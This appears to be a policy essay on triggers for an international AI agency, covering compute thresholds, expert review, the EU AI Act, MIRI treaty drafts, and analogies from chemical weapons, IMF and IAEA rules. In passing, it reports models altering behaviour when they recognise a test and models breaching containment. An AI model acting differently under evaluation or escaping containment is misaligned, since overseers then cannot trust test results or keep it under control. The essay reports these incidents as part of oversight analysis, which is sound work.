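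Still, OpenAI was already measuring both behaviours, so treaty drafters could now write a rule about them. Judgment matters most when a problem first appears. OpenAI's decision also covered only the release, and the model still existed inside the company. An agency would have to decide separately whether OpenAI could keep using it or train it further.

### Access and outlook

Experts who examine the same model can reach very different conclusions. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. If the agency had hired only the third, it might have missed a danger that the other two could see. Whoever picks the experts therefore has some influence over the finding, though the disagreement does not show that a formula would have been more accurate.

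Outside experts also depend on what the developer lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tested several Anthropic models under unpaid agreements. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR could also test the model directly for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR worked under the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2.

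Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had even less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the company's own report to assess its argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic could veto their review, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. After they began, Anthropic announced fuller access for independent evaluators, so they expected better terms in future.

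A treaty could give inspectors a right to this access, so they wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody asks the evaluator to soften a finding. But the right would have to cover internal records and staff as well as the model, and governments may resist giving foreign inspectors so much access.

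Even with full access, experts may share the developers' outlook, because few people outside the companies can test frontier models and the secretariat would probably recruit from a small professional circle. That outlook can affect a finding. In April 2026, Anthropic's higher biology threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" certain groups make weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such groups more productive in general. It rejected that reading because the company had a different risk in mind, and later changed the wording.

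Anthropic's reading was reasonable, but also convenient for a company that wanted to keep developing its models. A delegate from a country without an AI industry might have insisted on the literal reading. Experts can also lean toward finding danger, as a secretariat staffed by people who share MIRI's expectation of catastrophe probably would. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals could expose weak arguments in either direction.

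Evaluators have acknowledged limits in their methods. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. In its work on Opus 5.5, METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds or had particular alignment properties. A secretariat asked to approve a model would need to know at least whether it complied with the thresholds.

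Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema criticises the company for saying little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Experts can discount a test result for this reason, but without an estimate of the effect they have to guess by how much.

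Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty with Mythos Preview. The model did so well on many of the most objective tests that those tests were no longer very informative about its limits. The company had to rely more on noisy trends and on reports from its own employees, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Experts can still judge a model when such tests stop being useful, but they have less evidence to persuade a government that disagrees.

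## Designs that combine a number with a judgment

Most proposals for an international AI agency combine a numerical threshold with expert judgment. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training compute. In many of these proposals, crossing the threshold triggers a review in which people use test results to decide whether the developer may continue.

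### Four combinations

Drafters have at least four ways to do this. They differ mainly in who has to act, and in what happens if nobody does.

The simplest design is a screen followed by review. The agency's experts examine every run above the threshold and decide whether it may continue, while runs below the threshold go ahead unexamined. The imaginary laboratory's run would reach the experts only if the laboratory added its second training phase and that phase counted toward the threshold under the treaty. The experts might then discover how good the model is at breaking into computers, but only because the laboratory chose to train it further. The treaty also has to specify whether a run may continue during the review. The laboratory gains from any delay if the run may continue, but a slow review can have the effect of a ban if the run has to stop.

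A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the laboratory. Once a run crosses the threshold, the agency treats it as dangerous and the consequences follow. The laboratory may offer evidence that its run is an exception, and the experts judge whether the evidence is good enough. If they can't decide, the presumption stands. Under a screen, the same indecision could leave the agency without the finding it needs to stop the run.

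Drafters can also list known dangers and add a catch-all clause for anything else that fits a general description. An AI treaty might list training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and models trained on data about modifying viruses, then add "any other system capable of causing mass casualties". Staff could handle the listed cases almost mechanically and use the clause for cases nobody foresaw. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which governs the reporting of outbreaks, similarly pairs named diseases with general questions.

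The remaining design is a fixed line with a power to designate cases below it. The rule deals with everything above the line, while the staff or the council can bring in a particular model from below. The agency could designate the imaginary model in the fourth week, as soon as the laboratory reported its hacking skill. A catch-all clause binds a laboratory even if nobody has noticed its model, whereas a designation usually takes effect only when the agency makes it. That is fairer to the laboratory, but the agency has to find the model first. (The MIRI draft also has an emergency power for its Director-General.)

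### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act combines a presumption based on training compute with a power to designate models as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with a total of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with these capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The threshold doesn't apply to a model that can only forecast the weather, because such a model is not general-purpose.

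A developer whose training run crosses the threshold can continue it, but takes on duties that are far less burdensome than a halt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties. The developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The imaginary run would nominally be nine times over the European threshold.

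When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as test scores or forecasts of them, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards will make the model safe enough, because it regards safeguards as managing a risk the model still poses. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must let the developer respond to a draft decision. If it accepts the argument, the duties end, but the Commission can reopen the case when the facts change.

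A developer can also argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. A model that would have met it in 2024 might not in 2026. This helps the Commission concentrate on the frontier. It would suit an international agency less well, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

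The Commission may designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out what it must consider. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy that predates the 2026 amendments, starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The explanatory text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for an overall assessment that also considers the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives no formula for weighing these criteria, but the annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

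A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. Six months is a long time for a model that may be obsolete within a year, but the delay stops a company from tying up staff with repeated requests.

The Commission has had little time to use these powers. It appointed the scientific panel in June 2026 and gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to requests sent to OpenAI and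 Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed as a result. As of early December 2026, official records of a designation below the threshold or a successful rebuttal are hard to find, and there may be none.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Some independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a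 revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July.

A higher threshold would make the Commission's power to designate individual models more important. The present threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already covers the largest models, so the Commission would need to designate only unusually capable smaller ones. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it might also need to designate some models that are now covered automatically. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The note listed work on the criteria for systemic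 risk among the items the Commission could set aside. If the Commission raises the threshold first, it will rely more on criteria that it has not yet refined.

Staffing also limits how much judgment the system can provide. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. If 40 developers contested the presumption in the same year, the unit would have fewer than one person per case, even before assigning anyone to test models or look for dangerous ones below the threshold. The presumption partly protects the Commission from this shortage, because a developer's duties stay in force until staff have dealt with its argument.

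### An audit above the line

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would use a screen followed by a review from AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain, the United States, Japan and several others already had such institutes when the proposal appeared in 2025.

The institutes would first set a compute threshold, called an "initial filter" in the proposal, and decide how to count compute towards it. The proposal does not include a figure. A developer above the threshold would have to let public testers examine its model at intervals during training, with access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Other auditors, possibly private firms, would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have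 to make sure that development paused.

The threshold does little to constrain the experts here, because they set and revise it, test the model, and make the finding that leads to a pause. The threshold mainly spares small developers from review and keeps the institutes' workload manageable.

The wording also leaves unclear what happens if the institutes cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They "should be convinced" that it does not, but the duty to pause arises if they determine that it does. Testers may well be unable to conclude either. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If the treaty required the institutes to be convinced before a run could continue, it might therefore stop nearly every run above the threshold, whereas requiring them to prove danger would let through the models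 they understood least. A drafter could settle this in one sentence, but the choice might matter more than whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

One possible remedy is to state the acceptable risk as a number. The institutes could ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that risks stay below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of American nuclear regulation, which aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Lifland and colleagues illustrate their domestic proposal with a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month, which would add up to about 11 per cent over a year. Someone still has to estimate the risk before either number can serve as a trigger. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of failure records for pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape human control. Experts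 who disagreed over whether the risk was 0.5 or 2 per cent would therefore be relying on their own judgment.

Nationality is another difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Ziosi and others suggesting that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to recognise its results. If China set up an institute and joined, American officials would in practice judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, and each country would have to trust the other's findings. The proposal suggests that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. It could also send mixed teams to the model tests if both governments agreed.

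Other proposals combine staff review with a ban on the largest training runs. In a draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Bilge, only a joint international laboratory may train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Staff can use their judgment on medium-sized runs, but they cannot approve the largest, even if they believe them to be safe.

### Listed chemicals and forbidden purposes

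The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines lists of chemicals with a catch-all clause. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts, as do the ingredients for making it, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty therefore bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Chlorine, for example, is unlisted because factories and waterworks use so much of it, but filling a bomb with it is illegal.

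The treaty's inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to know where to look. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard agent, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 covers some chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year must declare it. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that fall between these two groups. The numbers work well here because companies can weigh their output and inspectors can check the records.

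Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but the treaty's drafters did not list them. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Using the poison as a weapon already broke the treaty, so governments could condemn the attack without an amendment. But the routine declarations and the one-tonne limit for Schedule 1 had never applied to Novichoks. The member states agreed to add them in November 2019. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty began, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

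The purpose clause covered a poison that the list had missed, but it gave inspectors no routine way to find it. The treaty lets a member that suspects a violation request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, but none did so in the first 25 years. A catch-all clause in an AI treaty could have the same weakness if governments were reluctant to accuse each other and inspectors checked only the runs on the list.

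Purpose would also be a poor test for AI. A large stock of sarin has no plausible civilian use, whereas a model that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help the hospital fix them or help a criminal get in. A laboratory can also build something dangerous without intending harm, and this case most worries the drafters of AI treaties. The clause would have to refer to capability or risk, and experts would have to decide what it covered, so a laboratory might break the law without knowing it. Designation avoids this because the laboratory's duties can begin when it receives notice.

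### What happens to 400 training runs

An invented example shows how screening training runs by compute changes the agency's mistakes. Suppose that laboratories plan 400 training runs in a year and that 8 would produce dangerous models. A compute threshold flags 40 runs, including 6 of the dangerous ones. The agency's reviewers catch 90 per cent of the dangerous runs they examine and wrongly stop 10 per cent of the safe ones. The agency could stop every flagged run, review only the flagged runs, or ignore the threshold and review all 400. The results include fractions because they are averages over many such years.

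| Design | Runs reviewed | Dangerous runs stopped (of 8) | Safe runs stopped (of 392) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Line, then review | 40 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Review of every run | 400 | 7.2 | 39.2 |

Adding staff review to a fixed technical trigger spares about 31 safe runs but lets through 0.6 additional dangerous ones. Reviewing every run catches the largest number of dangerous models, but it takes ten times the work. It also stops more safe runs than the trigger alone, because even careful reviewers wrongly flag many runs when nearly all the runs they examine are safe.

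The combined design misses 2.6 dangerous runs a year. Of these, 2 are below the line, where runs aren't reviewed, and 0.6 are reviewers' mistakes, so even perfect reviewers would leave more than three-quarters of the misses. Reviewing the 360 runs below the line would catch 1.8 more dangerous runs a year, but it would take 200 reviews to catch each one, compared with about 7 above the line.

The agency could do this with fewer reviews if it had the power to designate runs below the line and good leads on which ones to pick. Suppose whistleblowers and laboratories' own reports point the staff to 20 runs below the line, including one of the two dangerous ones. Reviewing those 20 would stop another 0.9 dangerous runs and 1.9 safe ones. In total, the agency would stop 6.3 dangerous runs and 5.3 safe ones with 60 reviews, which is more dangerous runs and fewer safe ones than the line alone would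 stop. If the staff picked the 20 runs at random instead, they would catch an extra dangerous run about once in ten years.

The example assumes that laboratories don't react to the line. If they shrank three of the six dangerous runs above the line to just below it, and those runs remained dangerous, reviewing only the runs above the line would stop just 2.7 dangerous runs, while reviewing every run would still stop 7.2.

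The best design also depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous run than to stop a safe one. The line alone stops 0.6 more dangerous runs than the line followed by review, but also 30.6 more safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the line alone is better only if missing a dangerous run is more than 51 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Someone who shares MIRI's expectation of catastrophe would put the ratio far higher. That person would want reviewers to examine as many runs as possible below the line, but would not let them release any run above it.

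## How each choice moves power between council and staff

Either choice can give power to the secretariat or to governments. Officials gain power by applying rules, even though a fixed numerical trigger leaves them little to decide and may seem to keep power with the states that wrote it. A general duty to look for danger gives staff much more to decide, but governments can still influence experts in many ways without changing the treaty.

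Political scientists study this as a problem of delegation. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a principal giving an agent conditional authority that the principal can take back. In an AI agency, the member states would be the principal and the secretariat their agent. The secretariat may work less hard than the states want, or steer policy towards its own preferences. States can reduce both problems by choosing the staff carefully, watching them and punishing them when they stray, though all of this takes resources.

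Hawkins and colleagues also separate discretion from autonomy. States grant discretion deliberately, by setting a goal and letting the agent choose the means. Autonomy is the freedom the agent still has once the states' controls are in place. Staff with a broad mandate may have little autonomy if a powerful government can get them dismissed, while a lack of oversight may give staff plenty of autonomy even under a narrow mandate. The choice of trigger mostly determines how much discretion the secretariat has, but its autonomy depends on who appoints and pays the staff and who can overrule them.

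### Staff power under a fixed number

Barnett and Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that international organisations draw their authority from two sources, expertise and the impersonal rules that officials apply. Both make officials look neutral, which they argue is what makes officials powerful. If they are right, a fixed trigger could strengthen a secretariat. A Director-General would be harder to accuse of bias for stopping an American training run because it had passed 10²⁴ FLOP than for stopping it only because some experts found the model worrying.

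Somebody also has to decide which cases a rule covers. Barnett and Finnemore give the example of the UN's refugee agency, whose working definition of a refugee greatly affects the lives of thousands of people. An AI secretariat would have similar power over the term "training run". MIRI's two drafts (the paper by Scher and colleagues, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) both define a training run to include "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a laboratory trains many versions of a model with different settings and keeps the best.

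Suppose a laboratory trains 20 versions, using 6 × 10²² FLOP for each. If the staff count them separately, each is legal with permission. If they count the search as a single run, it uses 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and breaks the ban. Under the definition, a "large-scale" search seems to count as a single run, but neither draft gives a figure for "large-scale", so an official would have to choose one.

The staff also have a say in exemptions. The council apparently can't exempt an activity the treaty doesn't name unless the Director-General has deemed the activity safe.

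In both drafts the Director-General has a less obvious power, which is to propose changes to the technical definitions. Under Article III of the book's draft, the council accepts the changes if a majority votes for them and rejects them otherwise, so members can only choose between the proposal and the existing rule.

A Director-General could use this to get a limit well below the one the council's middle member wants. In an invented example, the current limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the council has 15 members. Seven want a limit below 3 × 10²³, seven want one above it, and the middle member wants exactly that figure. The Director-General prefers a much lower limit and proposes 1.2 × 10²³. If members care only about how many times too high or too low a limit is, the middle member votes for the proposal, because it is 2.5 times too low and the current limit is more than three times too high. The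 seven who wanted a lower limit also vote for it, so it passes by eight votes to seven. The council could reject the proposal and hold out for a better one, but it may not have time in an emergency.

### Government power over an expert finding

UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. Hawkins and colleagues think the inspectors still had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Tierney, one of the four co-authors, later reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (2008). Tierney examined the months before the 2003 invasion, when the United States wanted the inspectors to report that Iraq was in breach of its obligations and posed a threat, and found that Washington could do very little to shape their behaviour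 or their reports.

Tierney argues that the inspectors answered to the Security Council as a whole. The council could give them new instructions only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so no single government could command them. This had frustrated France and Russia in the 1990s, when both wanted looser sanctions on Iraq. Loosening them required the inspectors to certify that Iraq had complied, which they never did.

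The two accounts are compatible, since governments can press experts hard and still fail to change what they report. The inspectors' independence protected their reports but gave them no control over what governments did next, and the United States invaded Iraq without the finding it had wanted.

Staffing and access offered governments better ways to influence the inspectors. The deputy head of the first inspection body, UNSCOM, was always an American, and one member of the Security Council secretly used UNSCOM for intelligence work that the council had not authorised. Iraq was far weaker than the governments that had sent the inspectors, but it controlled the sites they needed to see. After the inspectors left in December 1998, Iraq refused to let them back and demanded more protection for its sovereignty. The Security Council then replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staffing rules abolished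 the deputy's post, put diplomats on the inspection teams and gave the UN Secretary-General a role in choosing the head.

An AI secretariat that relied on its own judgment would face the same kinds of pressure. In both MIRI drafts the Director-General serves a four-year term that can be renewed once, so one who wants a second term has a reason not to offend the governments that decide on it. Both drafts also rely heavily on states' own intelligence services. A government that chooses which satellite images and intercepted messages to share can direct the staff's attention to a rival's laboratories and away from its own.

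Large states can do most of this better than small ones. They have the intelligence services and laboratories, they pay more of the budget, and many of the agency's experts would hope to work for their companies or governments later. A large state can telephone the Director-General where a small one might complain in public. It may not even need to call if the staff soften a finding because they expect to lose a vote on it.

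A fixed numerical trigger gives the staff some protection against states that press them to soften a finding. Experts can change "dangerous" to "potentially concerning" without anyone outside the agency noticing, but they can't report 1.2 × 10²⁴ as less than 10²⁴ without falsifying the count.

### The same trigger under two councils

MIRI's two drafts use the same numerical limits, so comparing them shows how much depends on the council.

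| | Book's draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most decisions | Majority | Every member must agree |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds majority | Every member must agree |
| Who pays for the agency | All member states, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members |
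| Who receives data on declared training runs | The agency's staff, who share it only if they find a violation | The staff, the United States and China |
| Who can block a treaty amendment | Any member state | Any council member |

In the book's draft, the five permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto. The ten elected members make up exactly two-thirds of the council, so they could appoint or dismiss a Director-General even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all objected. Washington and Beijing would probably not accept that. Scher and colleagues want the voting rules to reflect the real distribution of power over AI, and their proposal gives the United States and China nearly complete control. The two countries could amend the treaty for every other member without anyone else's vote.

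The drafts differ most in how easily a government can override the staff's expert judgment. Both let the staff pause a worrying run. Under the book's draft, a government would presumably need a majority of the council to overturn the pause. Under the other draft, each council member can veto any staff decision, so the United States could lift a pause on an American run the same day.

The staff would therefore have considerable power over a laboratory in Brazil or France, but hardly any over one in the United States or China, where most of the largest models come from. The veto would not, however, let either the US or Chinese government dictate the staff's findings, or dismiss the Director-General without the other's agreement. A Director-General who offended one of them could stay in office until the end of the four-year term, when either could refuse a second term.

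### An objection on day 29

Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, so a run of 10²³ FLOP can produce a model that used to take 10²⁴. The ban would then no longer stop the models its drafters meant it to stop. Both drafts let the Director-General respond by changing the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it.

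The Director-General lowers the ban to 10²³ FLOP. On day 29, the United States objects.

Under the book's Article III, the United States has one of 15 votes. The Director-General must first seek consensus. If there is none after 24 hours, the council votes, which leaves just enough time for a decision on day 30. If all members vote, eight votes would keep the lower limit, so the United States would need seven allies to defeat it.

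The United States could do better by staying away than by voting no. The council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, to hold a valid vote. If the United States and five allies stayed away, only nine members would remain, and the lower limit would lapse even if all nine wanted to extend it. Five absent allies would therefore help the United States more than six who attend and vote no. Drafters could prevent this tactic by having an emergency change continue unless the council votes to reject it.

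Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States can return the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP after day 30 just by withholding its approval. It could also argue that it was entitled to cancel the change on the first day. Under the treaty text, emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", but each council member also has a general veto over staff decisions, and according to the commentary, rapid decisions must survive that veto. If India had objected instead, it would have had no vote unless the council had expanded to include it.

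Even if the United States restored the old number, it would gain less than it seems. American runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would still need approval from Chinese inspectors, who could refuse each one. Runs of this size may also use only methods on a list that the staff maintain. The new method would not be on the list, and China could veto adding it. American laboratories still couldn't use the new method for a declared run of any size without China's consent.

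The book's draft has no such list, and the agency's own staff review the runs. If the council voted against them on the limit, the staff could still give notice that they needed more time to review each run that used the new method. The draft sets no limit on these extensions, although a state can appeal against excessive delay to the Director-General or the council. The staff could use these delays to impose much of the restriction that the council had refused to impose through a numerical limit. That might be prudent if the method were dangerous, but it would also be a clear example of the slippage that delegation theorists worry about.

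Neither draft specifies whether the Director-General may reissue an emergency change after it lapses. If reissuing is allowed, the Director-General could keep the lower limit in place without council approval by renewing it every thirty days. If it is not allowed, a laboratory with permission for a larger run would only have to wait for the thirty days to end.

### The exception made for Greece

Governments can also bend a fixed rule that blocks something they want. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that can't pay their foreign bills. Its Managing Director leads the staff, and its Executive Board represents the member states, with more votes for those that contribute more money. In 2002 the IMF adopted four criteria for loans above its normal limits, including a high probability that the country's public debt was sustainable.

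According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), the IMF wanted these criteria to limit discretion and make it less "vulnerable to pressure" from its members to lend when a programme would probably fail. The Board had considered a special provision for crises that might spread to other countries, but decided against it, partly because it could favor larger members.

The criteria were tested in 2010, when Greece needed a rescue. *Living with Rules* (Schadler, 2016) recounts that before the Board approved the loan, the staff had determined that Greek debt did not have a high probability of being sustainable, even if Greece did everything the programme required. Under the criteria, the IMF could not lend unless Greece's creditors accepted losses or other governments gave Greece substantial grants. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro-area governments firmly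 opposed making the creditors take losses.

The IMF's top lawyer advised that exempting Greece alone from the rule would violate the principle of equal treatment, so the IMF changed the rule to exempt any country whose crisis posed a high risk of spreading internationally. On 9 May 2010 the Board approved the exemption and the Greek loan in the same decision. AJOT's *IMF scraps loophole allowing bigger loans to stop contagion* puts the loan at 30 billion euros, the largest in the IMF's history relative to a country's share in it. The IMF later used the exemption for Ireland and Portugal.

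The member states got the result that most of them, by voting power, preferred. But the IEO says the change to the criteria was an internal matter, not made at the request of the IMF's European partners. Senior staff disagreed about whether Greece could pay, and those who doubted it wanted to support the loan without certifying that the debt was sustainable. The exception let them do so. The staff put it in two sentences of their long report on the Greek loan and gave the Board no advance notice. Few directors understood those sentences until one director raised the matter during the meeting. Governments had largely settled the outcome, but the staff wrote the exception and nearly got it approved without the Board fully understanding it.

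The rule still had some effect. If the criteria had required only the staff's overall opinion of the loan, the doubters might have been pressed to change that opinion without outsiders ever knowing. Instead the IMF had to change a written rule, which left evidence for its evaluators to find. The Board removed the exemption on 20 January 2016 (IMF 2016). Staff had argued, among other things, that it let countries put off dealing with their debts and encouraged reckless lending. Some economists thought the exemption was worth keeping. The Peterson Institute, an American think tank, criticised the IEO both for going too easy on the IMF's later handling of Greece and for implicitly endorsing the exemption's removal.

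An AI council could do something similar. Suppose a powerful member's laboratory wanted to exceed the compute limit, and its government argued that the run was vital to everyone's security. The staff would find it harder to disguise excess compute than to take an optimistic view of a country's debt, but the council could approve an exemption for "runs of strategic importance". Under equal treatment, other members could then use the exemption too, and it might remain long after the run that prompted it, as the IMF's exemption lasted almost six years. A treaty could make this harder by requiring several weeks' notice and a separate vote for any change that loosens the limit, and by barring the change from applying to a run already before the agency.

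## Nuclear safeguards: from counting material to judging states

Until the early 1990s, inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked mainly from fixed numbers, and since then they have relied more and more on judgments about each country as a whole. Their checks, known as safeguards, are meant to verify that countries without nuclear weapons aren't using material from reactors and fuel plants to build them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, these countries accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material.

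### Eight kilograms

The basic number is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines in its safeguards glossary as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235.

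The IAEA also estimated how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, and set goals for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity was missing.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
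| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, inspectors could meet the goal and still be about three weeks late. The actual delay would be slightly shorter, because the estimates leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

Between 1988 and 1995 the staff turned these numbers into the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often inspectors were to visit each type of facility and how much they were to check. Inspectors aimed for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the visit. The criteria treated every country as potentially able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so two identical reactors with the same fuel got the same inspections wherever they were. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the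 Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, praised this system as "resistant to political or other extraneous considerations".

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities roughly eightfold because they were far too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designers learned to use less. The objection is serious because a significant quantity is supposed to mark the point at which nobody can rule out a bomb.

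A lower figure would have been much harder to enforce. Inspectors check a plant's books with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between recorded and measured material is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium between stocktakes and the combined error is 1 per cent. The error is then 8 kilograms, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity" for plutonium, so a loss of that size could pass for ordinary inaccuracy. With a limit of 1 kilogram, the same problem would arise at a plant that handled only 100 kilograms. To apply that lower limit, the IAEA would have needed better instruments or more frequent stocktakes, and its members would have had to pay for them. The 8-kilogram figure was still in the IAEA's glossary in 2022.

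### What the count missed in Iraq

The IAEA reported no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material in 1990, when Iraq was building a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. They found that Iraq had been working on several methods of enriching uranium and had separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by autumn 1993.

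A more accurate count would not have solved the problem, because the inspectors had concentrated on the material and buildings that Iraq declared, and most of the weapons work was elsewhere. A country's declaration can be correct, in that everything on it is where the country says it is, without being complete. Under the criteria, inspectors went to places where countries had declared material, so a government that hid a plant also kept it from being inspected.

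The IAEA had broader legal powers than it used in practice. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, who was a senior lawyer at the IAEA for many years, points out that the standard safeguards agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, and that its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a country reported. Hans Blix, who led the agency at the time, compared the old practice to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light was better there.

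The North Korean case showed what a broader search could achieve. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had extracted plutonium from more fuel than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to a hidden waste store. In February 1993 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors called access to further sites "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and the inspectors could not force it to let them in.

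### The broader conclusion

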